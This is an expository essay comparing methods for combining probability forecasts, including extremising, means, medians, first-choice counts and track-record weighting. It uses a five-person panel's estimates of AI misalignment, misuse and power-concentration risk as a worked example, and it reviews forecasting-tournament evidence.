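Multiplying the log-odds by 2 turns 25% into 10% and 75% into 90%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why a combined forecast may need this kind of adjustment. First, probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so random errors near either end mostly push the average towards 50%. Averaging log-odds arguably removes this problem. Second, each forecaster knows only part of the evidence and sensibly stays closer to 50% to allow for the rest. The group knows more than any member, so its forecast should be more extreme than the average member's.

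The right factor depends on how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. In the previous section's example, separate evidence moved two experts from 50% to 25% each. The geometric mean of their odds gives 25%, and a factor of 2 corrects this to exactly 10%. The factor should be n for n forecasters with entirely separate evidence, and 1 if they all share the same evidence.

Using the factor n means adding the log-odds without dividing. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, defend this rule, called multiplicative pooling or "upco", for a case where someone who gives a claim a 40% probability reads a newspaper columnist who gives it 80%. Upco gives 73%, while the arithmetic mean gives 60%. They defend it because the result doesn't depend on the order in which someone reads several columnists. On the five-forecaster panel, upco would give misuse a probability of about one in 1.8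 million, although every member puts it between 4% and 7%. The five forecasters have surely read many of the same papers, so treating their evidence as separate counts the shared part five times.

People usually fit the extremising factor to past questions. In Satopää and colleagues' data, the best values ranged from 1.16 to 3.92. A factor chosen after the answers are known may overfit the dataset it was fitted to. On the Metaculus questions, a factor of 2.5 slightly improved the weighted Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but worsened the logarithmic score from 0.370 to 0.386. Metaculus forecasts were also underconfident in the early years and better calibrated later, so by then extremising had less to correct.

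Neyman and Roughgarden worked out a factor that needs no past data. They imagine that someone chooses a rule and an adversary then decides what each expert knows, so as to make the rule perform as badly as possible. The adversary must respect one condition, roughly that each new expert adds less when the group already knows more. The measure of success is how close the rule comes to the forecast of someone who has everybody's information. The best strategy of this kind is to take the experts' average and move it further from the starting point that they shared before they saw any evidence, by the factor:

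d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1 for a single expert, 1.29 for two and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, for large groups. The proof concerns experts who estimate a quantity, so applying it to log-odds is an analogy, and Neyman has expressed reservations about it. Still, on 899 Metaculus questions, the factor improved the weighted Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. Using the actual rate of "yes" answers, 36%, as the starting point instead of 50% improved the score further to 0.106, but nobody could have known that rate in advance.

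Multiplying the log-odds of all three risks by the same positive factor doesn't change their order. With a factor of 1.53, the panel's figures fall to 1.2% for misuse, 0.5% for misalignment and 0.2% for concentration, and misuse still comes first.

The order can change if the factor differs between risks, which happens when the factor depends on the number of forecasters and some of them skip a question. If only forecasters 1 and 5 had answered the question about misalignment, the geometric mean of their odds would give 3.7%, behind misuse at 5.3%. The factor is 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.53 for five, so extremising would lower misalignment to 1.5% and misuse to 1.2%, putting misalignment ahead because fewer people answered its question.

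A separate starting point for each risk can also reorder them. The formula is then:

extremised log-odds = b + d × (mean log-odds − b)

where b is the log-odds of the starting point. The table uses invented starting points, chosen on the idea that misuse has more precedents than the other two.

| Risk | Geometric mean of odds | Extremised from 50% | Starting point | Extremised from starting point |
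|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Misuse | 5.3% | 1.2% | 5% | 5.5% |
| Concentration | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1% | 2.6% |

Misalignment moves into first place because its forecasts are far above its low starting point, and extremising pushes them further up. The forecasts for misuse are close to its starting point, so they barely change. Extremising from these starting points makes more sense than extremising from 50%, which lowers the estimate for a rare risk even when all the evidence has raised it. But there is no historical frequency for an AI catastrophe, so someone would have to estimate the starting points, and that choice could decide the ranking.

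### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice between the two means became a public debate in 2022, when the philanthropic Future Fund offered prizes for essays that would change its estimates of AI risk. Bates argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that the best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI was about 1.6%. In the contest, a move below 7% counted as a major change.

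Bates started from a model by Joe Carlsmith in which catastrophe requires six steps, such as people having strong incentives to build powerful AI systems and the systems' makers failing to align them. Bates asked 42 people for the probability of each step, then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step and multiply the six. Just over half of the 5,000 results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The geometric mean of the odds was about 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities was about 9.6%, so the change the essay argued for depended on the choice of average.

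A commenter objected with an example in which a fair coin decides which of two biased coins to flip next, one that lands heads 99% of the time or one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the second flip is heads is 50%. The geometric mean of 99% and 1% is 9.9%, and it is also 9.9% for tails, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%. The objection applies to the geometric mean of probabilities, but Bates had used the geometric mean of odds. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel and give even odds, or 50%.

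The objection also holds for less symmetrical coins. If the second coin lands heads either 1% or 49% of the time, with equal probability, the probability of heads is 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives 9%. Someone who trusted the 9% would turn down favourable bets, as in the previous section's gamble for 500 units.

Another objection was to mixing different people's answers. Suppose one person gives each of the six steps 10% and another gives each 99%, so that their estimates for the whole catastrophe are one in a million and 94%. If one of them is right and nobody knows which, the chance is 47%. Drawing each step at random from either person gives results that average only 2.6%, because most draws combine some of the optimist's answers with some of the pessimist's. Bates checked how much this mattered by multiplying each respondent's own six answers. The geometric mean of odds rose from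 1.6% to 2.3% and the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%. Mixing had lowered the arithmetic mean by nearly half, but the choice of average still made a much larger difference, a factor of about seven.

The geometric mean of odds is a reasonable choice if the 5,000 numbers are opinions about one world from people who each have some of the evidence, but not if they are the risks in different worlds, any of which might be the real one. One commenter suggested pooling the respondents' opinions about each step with the geometric mean of odds, then taking the arithmetic mean over whatever uncertainty remained. Someone would still have to decide which disagreements are differences of opinion about one world and which represent different possible worlds.

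Bates answered that the average mattered less than the spread, because a fund should plan differently for a world where the risk is below 3% than for one where it is above 50%. That is a fair point about planning and a good reason to find out which world we are in. But a fund that has to commit money before it finds out still needs a single probability, and the 5% of results at 50% or higher should count in full when calculating it.

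## The median and the count of first choices

In Bates's model of AI risk, the median of the 5,000 results was just under 3%. With an odd number n of forecasters, the median is the estimate in position (n + 1) / 2 when the estimates are sorted, so for a panel of five it is the third.

| Risk | Lowest | Second | Middle | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.1% | 0.5% | **2%** | 20% | 60% |
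| Misuse | 4% | 5% | **5%** | 6% | 7% |
| Concentration | 0.1% | 0.2% | **8%** | 10% | 12% |

Concentration has the highest median, at 8%. Dietrich and List (2026) point out in *Collective intelligence through aggregation* that the median is the only figure that one majority considers not too high and another majority considers not too low. Forecasters 1, 2 and 3 think 8% is not too high, and forecasters 3, 4 and 5 think it is not too low.

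The median ignores how far the other estimates lie from the middle. If forecaster 5 put misalignment at 3% instead of 60%, the median would still be 2%, but the arithmetic mean would fall from 16.5% to 5.1%, taking misalignment from first place to last. The arithmetic mean is the number with the smallest total squared distance to the estimates, so a distant estimate can change it a lot. The median is the number with the smallest total distance. Raising a candidate value by one point adds a point of distance for every estimate below it and removes a point for every estimate above it, however far away they are, so the total is smallest when as many estimates lie above the value as below.

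With an odd number of forecasters, the median is the same on the probability and log-odds scales because it depends only on the order of the estimates. The choice of scale therefore doesn't affect it, as it does the mean. With an even number, the choice matters because the median is usually taken as the point halfway between the two middle estimates. Without forecaster 3, the middle estimates for misalignment are 0.5% and 20%. The halfway point on the probability scale is 10.3%, which puts misalignment first. On the log-odds scale it is 3.4%, which puts misalignment behind misuse at 5.5%.

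### The jump at the majority point

When a panel splits into two camps, the median depends on the forecaster between them. If forecaster 3 raises misalignment from 2% to 9%, the median becomes 9% and misalignment replaces concentration in first place. The same change would raise the arithmetic mean only from 16.5% to 17.9%. If forecaster 3 instead lowers concentration from 8% to 4%, misuse comes first. Forecasters 1 and 2 could also change the winner by crossing to the other camp, but neither forecaster 4 nor forecaster 5 can change it alone.

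The jump can be much larger. Suppose that 51 of 101 forecasters put a risk at 0.1% and the other 50 put it at 20%. The median is 0.1%. If one forecaster moves from 0.1% to 20%, the median becomes 20%, two hundred times as high. The arithmetic mean moves from just under 10% to just over it, and the geometric mean of odds moves from 1.5% to 1.6%.

A larger majority makes the median stable only until enough forecasters switch sides. With 60 forecasters at 0.1% and 41 at 20%, nine of the 60 could switch to 20% without changing the median, but a tenth would move it from 0.1% to 20%. Two surveys of the same field a year apart could therefore show a large rise or fall in concern when hardly anyone had changed their mind.

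### Careless and strategic answers

Many surveys of AI researchers report medians, partly because a few careless answers have little effect on them, though Saeri and colleagues report panel means. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported that about 800 visitors to an agricultural fair had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Dietrich and List note that a few guesses of zero or a million pounds would not have changed the median.

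The median is also less sensitive to the mistakes that damage the two means. If forecaster 5 meant to write 6% for misalignment but typed 60%, the median would stay at 2%, while the arithmetic mean would rise from 5.7% to 16.5%. A mistaken 0% for misuse would leave the median at 5% but make the geometric mean of odds zero. Two mistaken estimates on a panel of five can never push the median outside the range of the other three. This limits the error tightly for misuse, where the estimates are close together, but only loosely for misalignment, where the other three might be 0.5%, 2% and 20%.

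Small random errors also affect the median less. Baron and colleagues observe that they pull the arithmetic mean, but not the median, towards 50%. If forecasters who share the same view of the world err upwards as often as downwards, about half their estimates fall on each side of the true figure, however large the errors are.

Forecasters may also misreport their estimates on purpose. Forecaster 4 believes that misalignment has a 20% probability and expects the group's mean to be 16.5%. By reporting 37.4% instead, forecaster 4 can raise the mean to 20%. Exaggerating would not change the median, which would stay at 2% even if forecaster 4 reported 100%.

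Laraki and Varloot (2021) explain in *Level-Strategypoof Belief Aggregation and Application to Majority Judgment under Uncertainty* that an organiser can pay experts for accuracy when an event will soon happen or not, but that this doesn't work when the event is far off or would be a disaster. In those cases, the rule for combining estimates must itself give experts no reason to misreport. They restate a theorem by Moulin, which assumes that each person wants the result as close as possible to their own estimate. Under that assumption, every rule that treats everyone equally and never rewards a false report takes the median of the n estimates together with n + 1 fixed numbers chosen in advance. A panel of five needs six fixed numbers. Three at 0% and three at 100% give the ordinary median, while two at 0% and four at 100% give the second-highest estimate.

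The median protects each risk's figure from strategic misreporting, but it doesn't protect the ranking. Suppose a forecaster gives misuse 10% and concentration 9%, a second gives them 5% and 3%, and a third gives them 8% and 12%. The medians are 8% for misuse and 9% for concentration. The first forecaster, who thinks misuse should come first, can write 1% for concentration instead of 9%. Concentration's median then drops to 3%, and misuse ranks first. A forecaster who cares more about budgets than probabilities has an incentive to do this.

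### When the minority is right

The median's insensitivity to distant estimates is useful when those estimates are mistakes, but it is a serious fault when they are warnings. Suppose nine engineers assess a dam. Four have examined samples drilled from its core and put the chance of failure this winter at 30%. The other five have not seen the samples and say 0.1%. The median is 0.1%, and it would stay there if the four raised their estimate to 90%. The arithmetic mean is 13.4%. People living below the dam would have good reason to reject the median as a guide, even if they didn't know which engineers were better informed.

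The median worked well for the ox because the visitors' errors fell on both sides of the truth. Dietrich and List prove that a group's median becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, provided the judges are independent and each is more likely than not to avoid guessing too high, and more likely than not to avoid guessing too low. They call these assumptions very unrealistic. Judges share evidence, which may mislead them all. If judges are usually but not always competent, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but they never become almost certain to be right. People may share a tendency to underestimate events like an AI catastrophe because nothing similar has happened before. If more than half of a panel makes that mistake, the median will also be too low, and adding more people of the same kind will make it more stable but not more accurate.

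The median also can't combine separate pieces of evidence, because with an odd number of experts it always repeats one person's estimate. For the two experts in the earlier example, whose separate evidence should combine to 10%, the median is 25%, the same as both means. Statisticians call this waste of information *inefficiency*. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) proves that it affects every average that stays strictly between the lowest and highest forecasts when forecasters disagree.

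Engineers who plan for earthquakes face the same choice of average. They combine rival models of faults and ground motion, each of which gives a yearly frequency for shaking above a certain strength. *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that a decision-maker who needs a single figure should always use the mean rather than a fractile such as the median. OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps* shows mean and median maps of the United States side by side, with a warning that outlying models can dominate the mean. That is a good reason to examine those models, but not to ignore them. Ake, of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also aims to estimate the mean, and concludes from the mean's sensitivity that an analysis must include and evaluate every important source of uncertainty.

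A group could keep the median's resistance to strategic answers but give a minority more influence by using an estimate above the median. The fourth-lowest of the five estimates is 20% for misalignment, 10% for concentration and 6% for misuse, so misalignment ranks first. Dietrich and List call this kind of rule a quantile rule, and report that a suitable position can correct a bias that the judges share. Choosing that position requires knowing the direction and size of the bias. Nobody has the data to measure it for a catastrophe that has never happened, and moving from the third estimate to the fourth changes which risk ranks first.

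### Counting first choices

Some surveys rank risks by how many people name each one as their first choice or among their top three, rather than by probability. On the five-forecaster panel, concentration gets three first choices, misalignment two and misuse none.

The count ignores the size of the gaps between estimates. Forecaster 3, who gives concentration 8% and misuse 4%, counts as much as forecaster 5, who gives misalignment 60% and misuse 5%. The count also ignores how high the estimates are. If all five forecasters divided every estimate by a thousand, it would stay the same, although there would be almost no reason to worry.

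A count of first choices can also rank a different risk first than the median does. Suppose three forecasters give misuse 2%, 5% and 3%, and give concentration 1%, 4% and 20%. Misuse is the first choice of two of the three forecasters, but concentration has the higher median, 4% against 3%.

The count of first choices also ignores every ranking below first place. The lecture notes *Voting Rules* include an example in which three of five voters rank the option with the most first choices last, while all five rank another option first or second. Similarly, every forecaster on the panel ranks misuse second. If the survey asked for each person's top two risks, misuse would get five mentions, concentration three and misalignment two. If it asked for the top three, each risk would get five mentions, because there are only three risks. The number of picks a questionnaire allows can therefore affect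 which risk comes first.

Comparing the risks two at a time uses more of each person's ranking than counting first choices does. On the panel, concentration beats each of the other two risks by three votes to two. Misuse wins instead if two more people join, one who ranks misalignment first, misuse second and concentration third, and one who ranks misuse first. Misuse then has one first choice against three each for the others, but it beats each of them by four votes to three. *Voting Methods* describes a similar election, in which a candidate with only six first places beats every rival one on one.

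### Majorities that run in a circle

Pairwise votes have a worse problem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In this invented example, three people estimate the three risks.

| Person | Misalignment | Misuse | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 1% | 10% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 1% | 10% |

- A and C think misalignment is more probable than misuse.
- A and B think misuse is more probable than concentration.
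- B and C think concentration is more probable than misalignment.

Each risk beats one rival by two votes to one and loses to the other by the same margin, so no risk ranks first, even though each person's own ranking is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls this Condorcet's paradox.

A committee that votes in rounds might not notice that its preferences run in a circle. If it compares misalignment with misuse first, misalignment wins and then loses to concentration. If it compares misuse with concentration first, misuse wins and then loses to misalignment. The risk that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes decides which risk ranks first.

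Ranking by a single number for each risk can't produce a circle, because numbers have an order, but it can produce a tie. Here all three medians are 5% and all three arithmetic means are 5.3%. If C raised the estimate for concentration from 10% to 20%, concentration's arithmetic mean would rise to 8.7% and break the tie in means, but the medians and the pairwise votes would not change.

The median can give inconsistent estimates when questions are linked. Suppose that at most one of the three catastrophes can happen. The five-forecaster panel's medians add up to 15%, but the median of the forecasters' own totals is 18.5%. Dietrich and List find the same problem when experts estimate productivity, employment and national output, where output must equal productivity times employment. They propose choosing some questions as basic, taking medians for those and calculating the rest, but the results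 can depend on which questions are chosen.

### What it takes to change the winner

On the panel of five, one forecaster can change which risk ranks first under every rule. The rules differ more on a panel of fifteen made up of three copies of each original forecaster. The last column gives the smallest number of forecasters on this larger panel who could change the top risk by revising only their estimates for misalignment.

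| Rule | Estimates that move it most | Winner | One change that is enough on the panel of five | People needed on the panel of fifteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | The highest | Misalignment | Forecaster 5 lowers misalignment from 60% to 7% | 3 |
| Geometric mean of odds | Those closest to 0% or 100% | Misuse | Forecaster 1 raises misalignment from 0.1% to 1.5% | 1 |
| Median | Those in the middle | Concentration | Forecaster 3 raises misalignment from 2% to 9% | 2 |
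| First choices | Those that change a person's top risk | Concentration | Forecaster 3 raises misalignment from 2% to 9% | 2 |

Under the geometric mean of odds, only one person could change the result alone, and that person would have to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 75%. Under the median, two people would only have to raise theirs from 2% to 9%. Under the arithmetic mean, all three people at 60% would have to lower their estimates, because any two of them would keep misalignment in first place even if the third gave 0%.

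## Weighting forecasters by track record

Most of the calculations so far have weighted the five panel members equally. Track-record weighting instead scores each forecaster's past predictions and converts the scores into weights. These weights can be used with either of the two means or with the median, since each has a weighted version.

### From scores to weights

Suppose forecasters 3 and 4 both answered four questions that have since resolved. The table shows their invented answers and how their Brier scores are calculated.

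| Question | Outcome | Forecaster 3 | Squared error | Forecaster 4 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| 2 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 20% | 0.04 |
| 3 | No | 30% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 4 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Brier score | | | 0.075 | | 0.153 |

Someone who answered 50% every time would get a Brier score of 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) divides the skill behind a good score into calibration, where stated probabilities match how often things happen, and resolution, where events that happen get higher probabilities than events that don't. Calibration alone improves the score only slightly. Of the Metaculus questions described earlier, 36% resolved as "yes", so someone who answered 36% every time would be perfectly calibrated but would still score 0.23.

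The simplest conversion makes each forecaster's weight proportional to one divided by their score, which gives 67% of the weight to forecaster 3 and 33% to forecaster 4. Another is Raiffa's rule, from the section on the arithmetic mean, which makes the weights proportional to the joint probability each forecaster gave the four outcomes. That probability was 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.302 for forecaster 3 and 0.144 for forecaster 4, so the weights are 68% and 32%.

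The two conversions give similar weights after four questions but very different ones after forty. If the same pattern repeated ten times, the Brier scores wouldn't change and forecaster 3 would still have 67% of the weight. Under Raiffa's rule the ratio of 2.1 to 1 would grow to about 1,700 to 1, giving forecaster 3 practically all the weight. Raiffa's rule makes sense if one forecaster's model is right and it gradually becomes clear which one as evidence accumulates. The conversion from Brier scores suits forecasters who all know something and differ in skill.

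Either way, the forecasters need to have answered the same questions. Someone who picks easy ones can get an excellent score without any skill.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is the best-known method for weighting experts by performance. Government agencies and others have used it to estimate quantities that nobody can measure directly. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains how it works.

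Experts answer the questions of interest and a set of test questions from their own field, called seed questions. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible range into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions.

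The calibration score measures how far an expert departs from that pattern. With M seed questions, sₖ the share of true values that fell in interval k, and pₖ the share that should have, the analyst calculates:

D = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst reads from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. On ten questions, the highest possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true value falls below their range, one above it and four in each middle interval. The score falls to 0.10 with two true values beyond each end, and to about 0.002 with three beyond each end.

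An expert could be well calibrated by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which compares the expert's distribution with an even spread over an interval that covers everyone's answers. On a question answered as a percentage, an expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and one who gives 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their calibration and information scores, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. Suppose a cautious expert has a calibration score of 0.83 and an information score of 0.55, for a product of 0.46. A confident expert with scores of 0.10 and 1.21 has a product of 0.12 and gets 21% of the weight. If two more true values fall outside the confident expert's ranges, their calibration score drops to 0.002 and their weight to less than 1%.

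To set the cut-off, the analyst tries each expert's calibration score and keeps the one that gives the combined forecast the best product on the seed questions. This can concentrate the weight on very few experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies and found that in 12 of them the weighted combination had the same score as the best expert, as it would if that expert held all the weight.

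Most experts do badly on seed questions. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, while only 6.7% of 222 combined forecasts did. This supports combining experts more than it supports any particular set of weights.

Cooke objects to adding up Brier scores question by question, because an expert who gives heads a 50% chance on every toss of a coin of unknown composition gets the same total after 100 heads as after 50 heads and 50 tails. The objection is fair if the score is meant to test one person's calibration. It matters less for weighting, which compares people, because a colleague who noticed that the coin always landed heads would soon have a much better score.

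### Does performance weighting beat equal weighting?

Performance weights beat equal weights on the seed questions in 32 of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, which date from 2006 to early 2015. This comparison favors performance weights, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to test them. A true test would use the questions of interest, but their answers rarely become known.

Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies when scored on calibration multiplied by information, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. The performance-weighted forecasts had about twice the information but only about three-quarters of the calibration score, so their ranges were narrower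 and somewhat less reliable. Someone planning for a catastrophe might sensibly prefer the wider ranges from equal weighting.

Earlier checks disagreed. Clemen, who first raised the problem, removed one seed question at a time and predicted it with weights based on the others. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 studies but none in a later set of 40.

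Cooke argues that testing performance weights by leaving out one question at a time is biased against them. Suppose one expert gives heads 80%, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Under Raiffa's rule the experts deserve equal weights, and the combined forecast is 50%. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only 32%. Leaving out one head likewise gives the missing head only 32%. Performance weighting therefore does badly on all ten tosses, although weights based on the full record would have given the best available forecast.

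Eggstaff and colleagues avoided this by testing every possible split in 62 studies, and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal weights. The performance-weighted median was also closer to the truth than the equally weighted median in 74% of 75 million predictions. On balance the evidence favours performance weights for the kinds of quantities in these studies, but in one study from San Diego they did worse than equal weights no matter how many seed questions were used to set them.

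All of this evidence concerns quantities, such as the concentration of a pollutant, rather than yes-or-no events. Cooke proposed a version for events, but Hanea and Nane note that analysts have rarely used it and that it needs many more seed questions.

### How much weight changes the winner

The five-forecaster panel shows how good a record would have to be to matter. Let w be the total weight of forecasters 4 and 5, who share it equally, while forecasters 1, 2 and 3 share the remainder equally. Equal weighting gives w = 40%. The weighted arithmetic means, in percentage points, are:

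- misalignment = 0.87 + 39.13w
- misuse = 5 + w
- concentration = 10 − 9.85w

Misalignment overtakes concentration when 48.98w exceeds 9.13, or when w is above 18.6%. The weighted geometric mean of odds is also linear in w, but on the log-odds scale, where misalignment is −5.36 + 4.87w, misuse is −2.96 + 0.19w and concentration is −2.21 − 4.35w. The weighted median is the estimate at which the forecasters' weights, added from the lowest estimate up, reach half of the total.

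| Weighted rule | Concentration first | Misuse first | Misalignment first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | w below 18.6% | Never | w above 18.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | w below 16.5% | w from 16.5% to 51.4% | w above 51.4% |
| Median | w below 50% | Never | w above 50% |

All three rules rank concentration first when w, the combined weight of forecasters 4 and 5, is below 16.5%, and misalignment first when it is above 51.4%. If the track records differed enough, the choice of rule would therefore not affect which risk ranks first. Reaching the lower threshold would require giving forecasters 1, 2 and 3 each about 3.4 times the weight of forecaster 4 or 5. For the upper one, forecasters 4 and 5 would each need only about 1.6 times the weight of any other forecaster.

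A real difference in forecasters' accuracy may not settle which risk ranks first. Suppose forecasters 1, 2 and 3 each have a Brier score of 0.10, and forecasters 4 and 5 each have 0.20.

| Weight in proportion to | w | Arithmetic mean ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| One divided by the score | 25.0% | Misalignment, 10.7% against 7.5% for concentration |
| Improvement on the 0.25 that constant answers of 50% would earn | 18.2% | Concentration, 8.2% against 8.0% for misalignment |
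| One divided by the square of the score | 14.3% | Concentration, 8.6% against 6.5% for misalignment |

All three formulas give more weight to more accurate forecasters, and the Brier score doesn't determine which one to use. With enough past questions, an analyst could test which formula predicts best, but those would again be ordinary questions.

### Whose record is better

Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a five-year forecasting competition organised by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It picked a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 volunteers. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy, mostly on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as reliably at 300 days as ordinary forecasters could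 at 60, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. That advantage is impressive, but 300 days is much shorter than the horizon of a question about the rest of the century.

The best test of superforecasters against subject experts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants forecast both near-term events and threats to humanity by 2100. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in 2025, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* puts the gap between the most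 and least accurate groups at 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

On AI, both groups underestimated progress, and superforecasters did so by more.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25.0% |
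| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were scored as yes-or-no questions that resolved "yes", these averages would give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. Weighting the groups in inverse proportion to their scores would give the experts 58% of the weight. Both groups did worse than they would have by answering 50% every time. But all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they provide more evidence than one independent question would but considerably less than four.

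Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Weighting forecasters by their accuracy on climate technology would therefore favour the superforecasters, whereas using AI questions would favour the experts.

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Strict track-record weighting would give these algorithms a large share of the weight. The "no change" algorithm gives an unprecedented catastrophe a probability of zero, which would make the weighted geometric mean of odds zero too. It scored well partly on questions about unlikely events that didn't happen, so its score doesn't show how to judge unlikely events that might happen.

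Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts. That gain was more than five times the gap in accuracy between superforecasters and experts.

### Short-term accuracy and long-run estimates

The Institute also tested whether participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions tended to give higher or lower estimates of long-run risk. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The Institute concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run assessments are most credible.

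The test compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their opinions about long-run risk, because nobody knows the true risks. It therefore doesn't show that forecasting skill is useless for long-run risk. If the correlation really is zero, accuracy weights would leave the combined estimate roughly where equal weights put it. On the five-forecaster panel, w would stay near 40%, where the three rules give three different winners. The test could also have missed a modest real correlation, because scores based on 38 questions contain a lot of luck, which pushes any measured correlation towards zero.

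Later checks have mostly found the same thing about AI progress. In the Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey, the median expert in late 2025 expected the best AI system to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A commenter objected that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved only two more than earlier models had between them. The Institute wrote that it looked forward to finding out which panellists were most accurate and what they believed about other topics, a comparison that would bear directly on how to weight their forecasts.

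The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 on the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the research organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Superforecasters now expect AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, while experts expect this in 2030. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. Weighting forecasters by their 2022 forecasts would therefore penalise superforecasters for a view they have since revised.

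### From ordinary questions to unprecedented ones

Track-record weighting assumes that people who forecast accurately on questions with known answers will also do so on questions without them. This assumption has some merit, because good forecasters on any subject tend to ask how often similar things have happened and to notice when they are guessing. Members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in the tournament, would be a poor choice of authority on extinction. Track records are a reasonable way to exclude careless forecasters.

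Choosing among people who are all competent is harder. Hanea and Nane advise analysts to ask seed questions in the same format as the questions of interest, because they see no reason to expect skill at one kind of task to transfer to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Ideally, the seed questions should also be predictions in the same field. When a subject is too new for that, analysts use questions from a related one. For example, when a parasite first infected a species of oyster, they asked about the same parasite in another species and a related parasite in the same species. It is hard to say what the related subject would be for a takeover by AI systems.

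AI systems' forecasting skill has also failed to transfer fully, even to a closely related kind of question. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a set of ordinary forecasting questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. In a competition that summer, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points a question, which Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, considers too little to distinguish from chance. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts an earlier test in which the systems of the time were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. Human forecasters may transfer their skill better,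 but that needs its own test.

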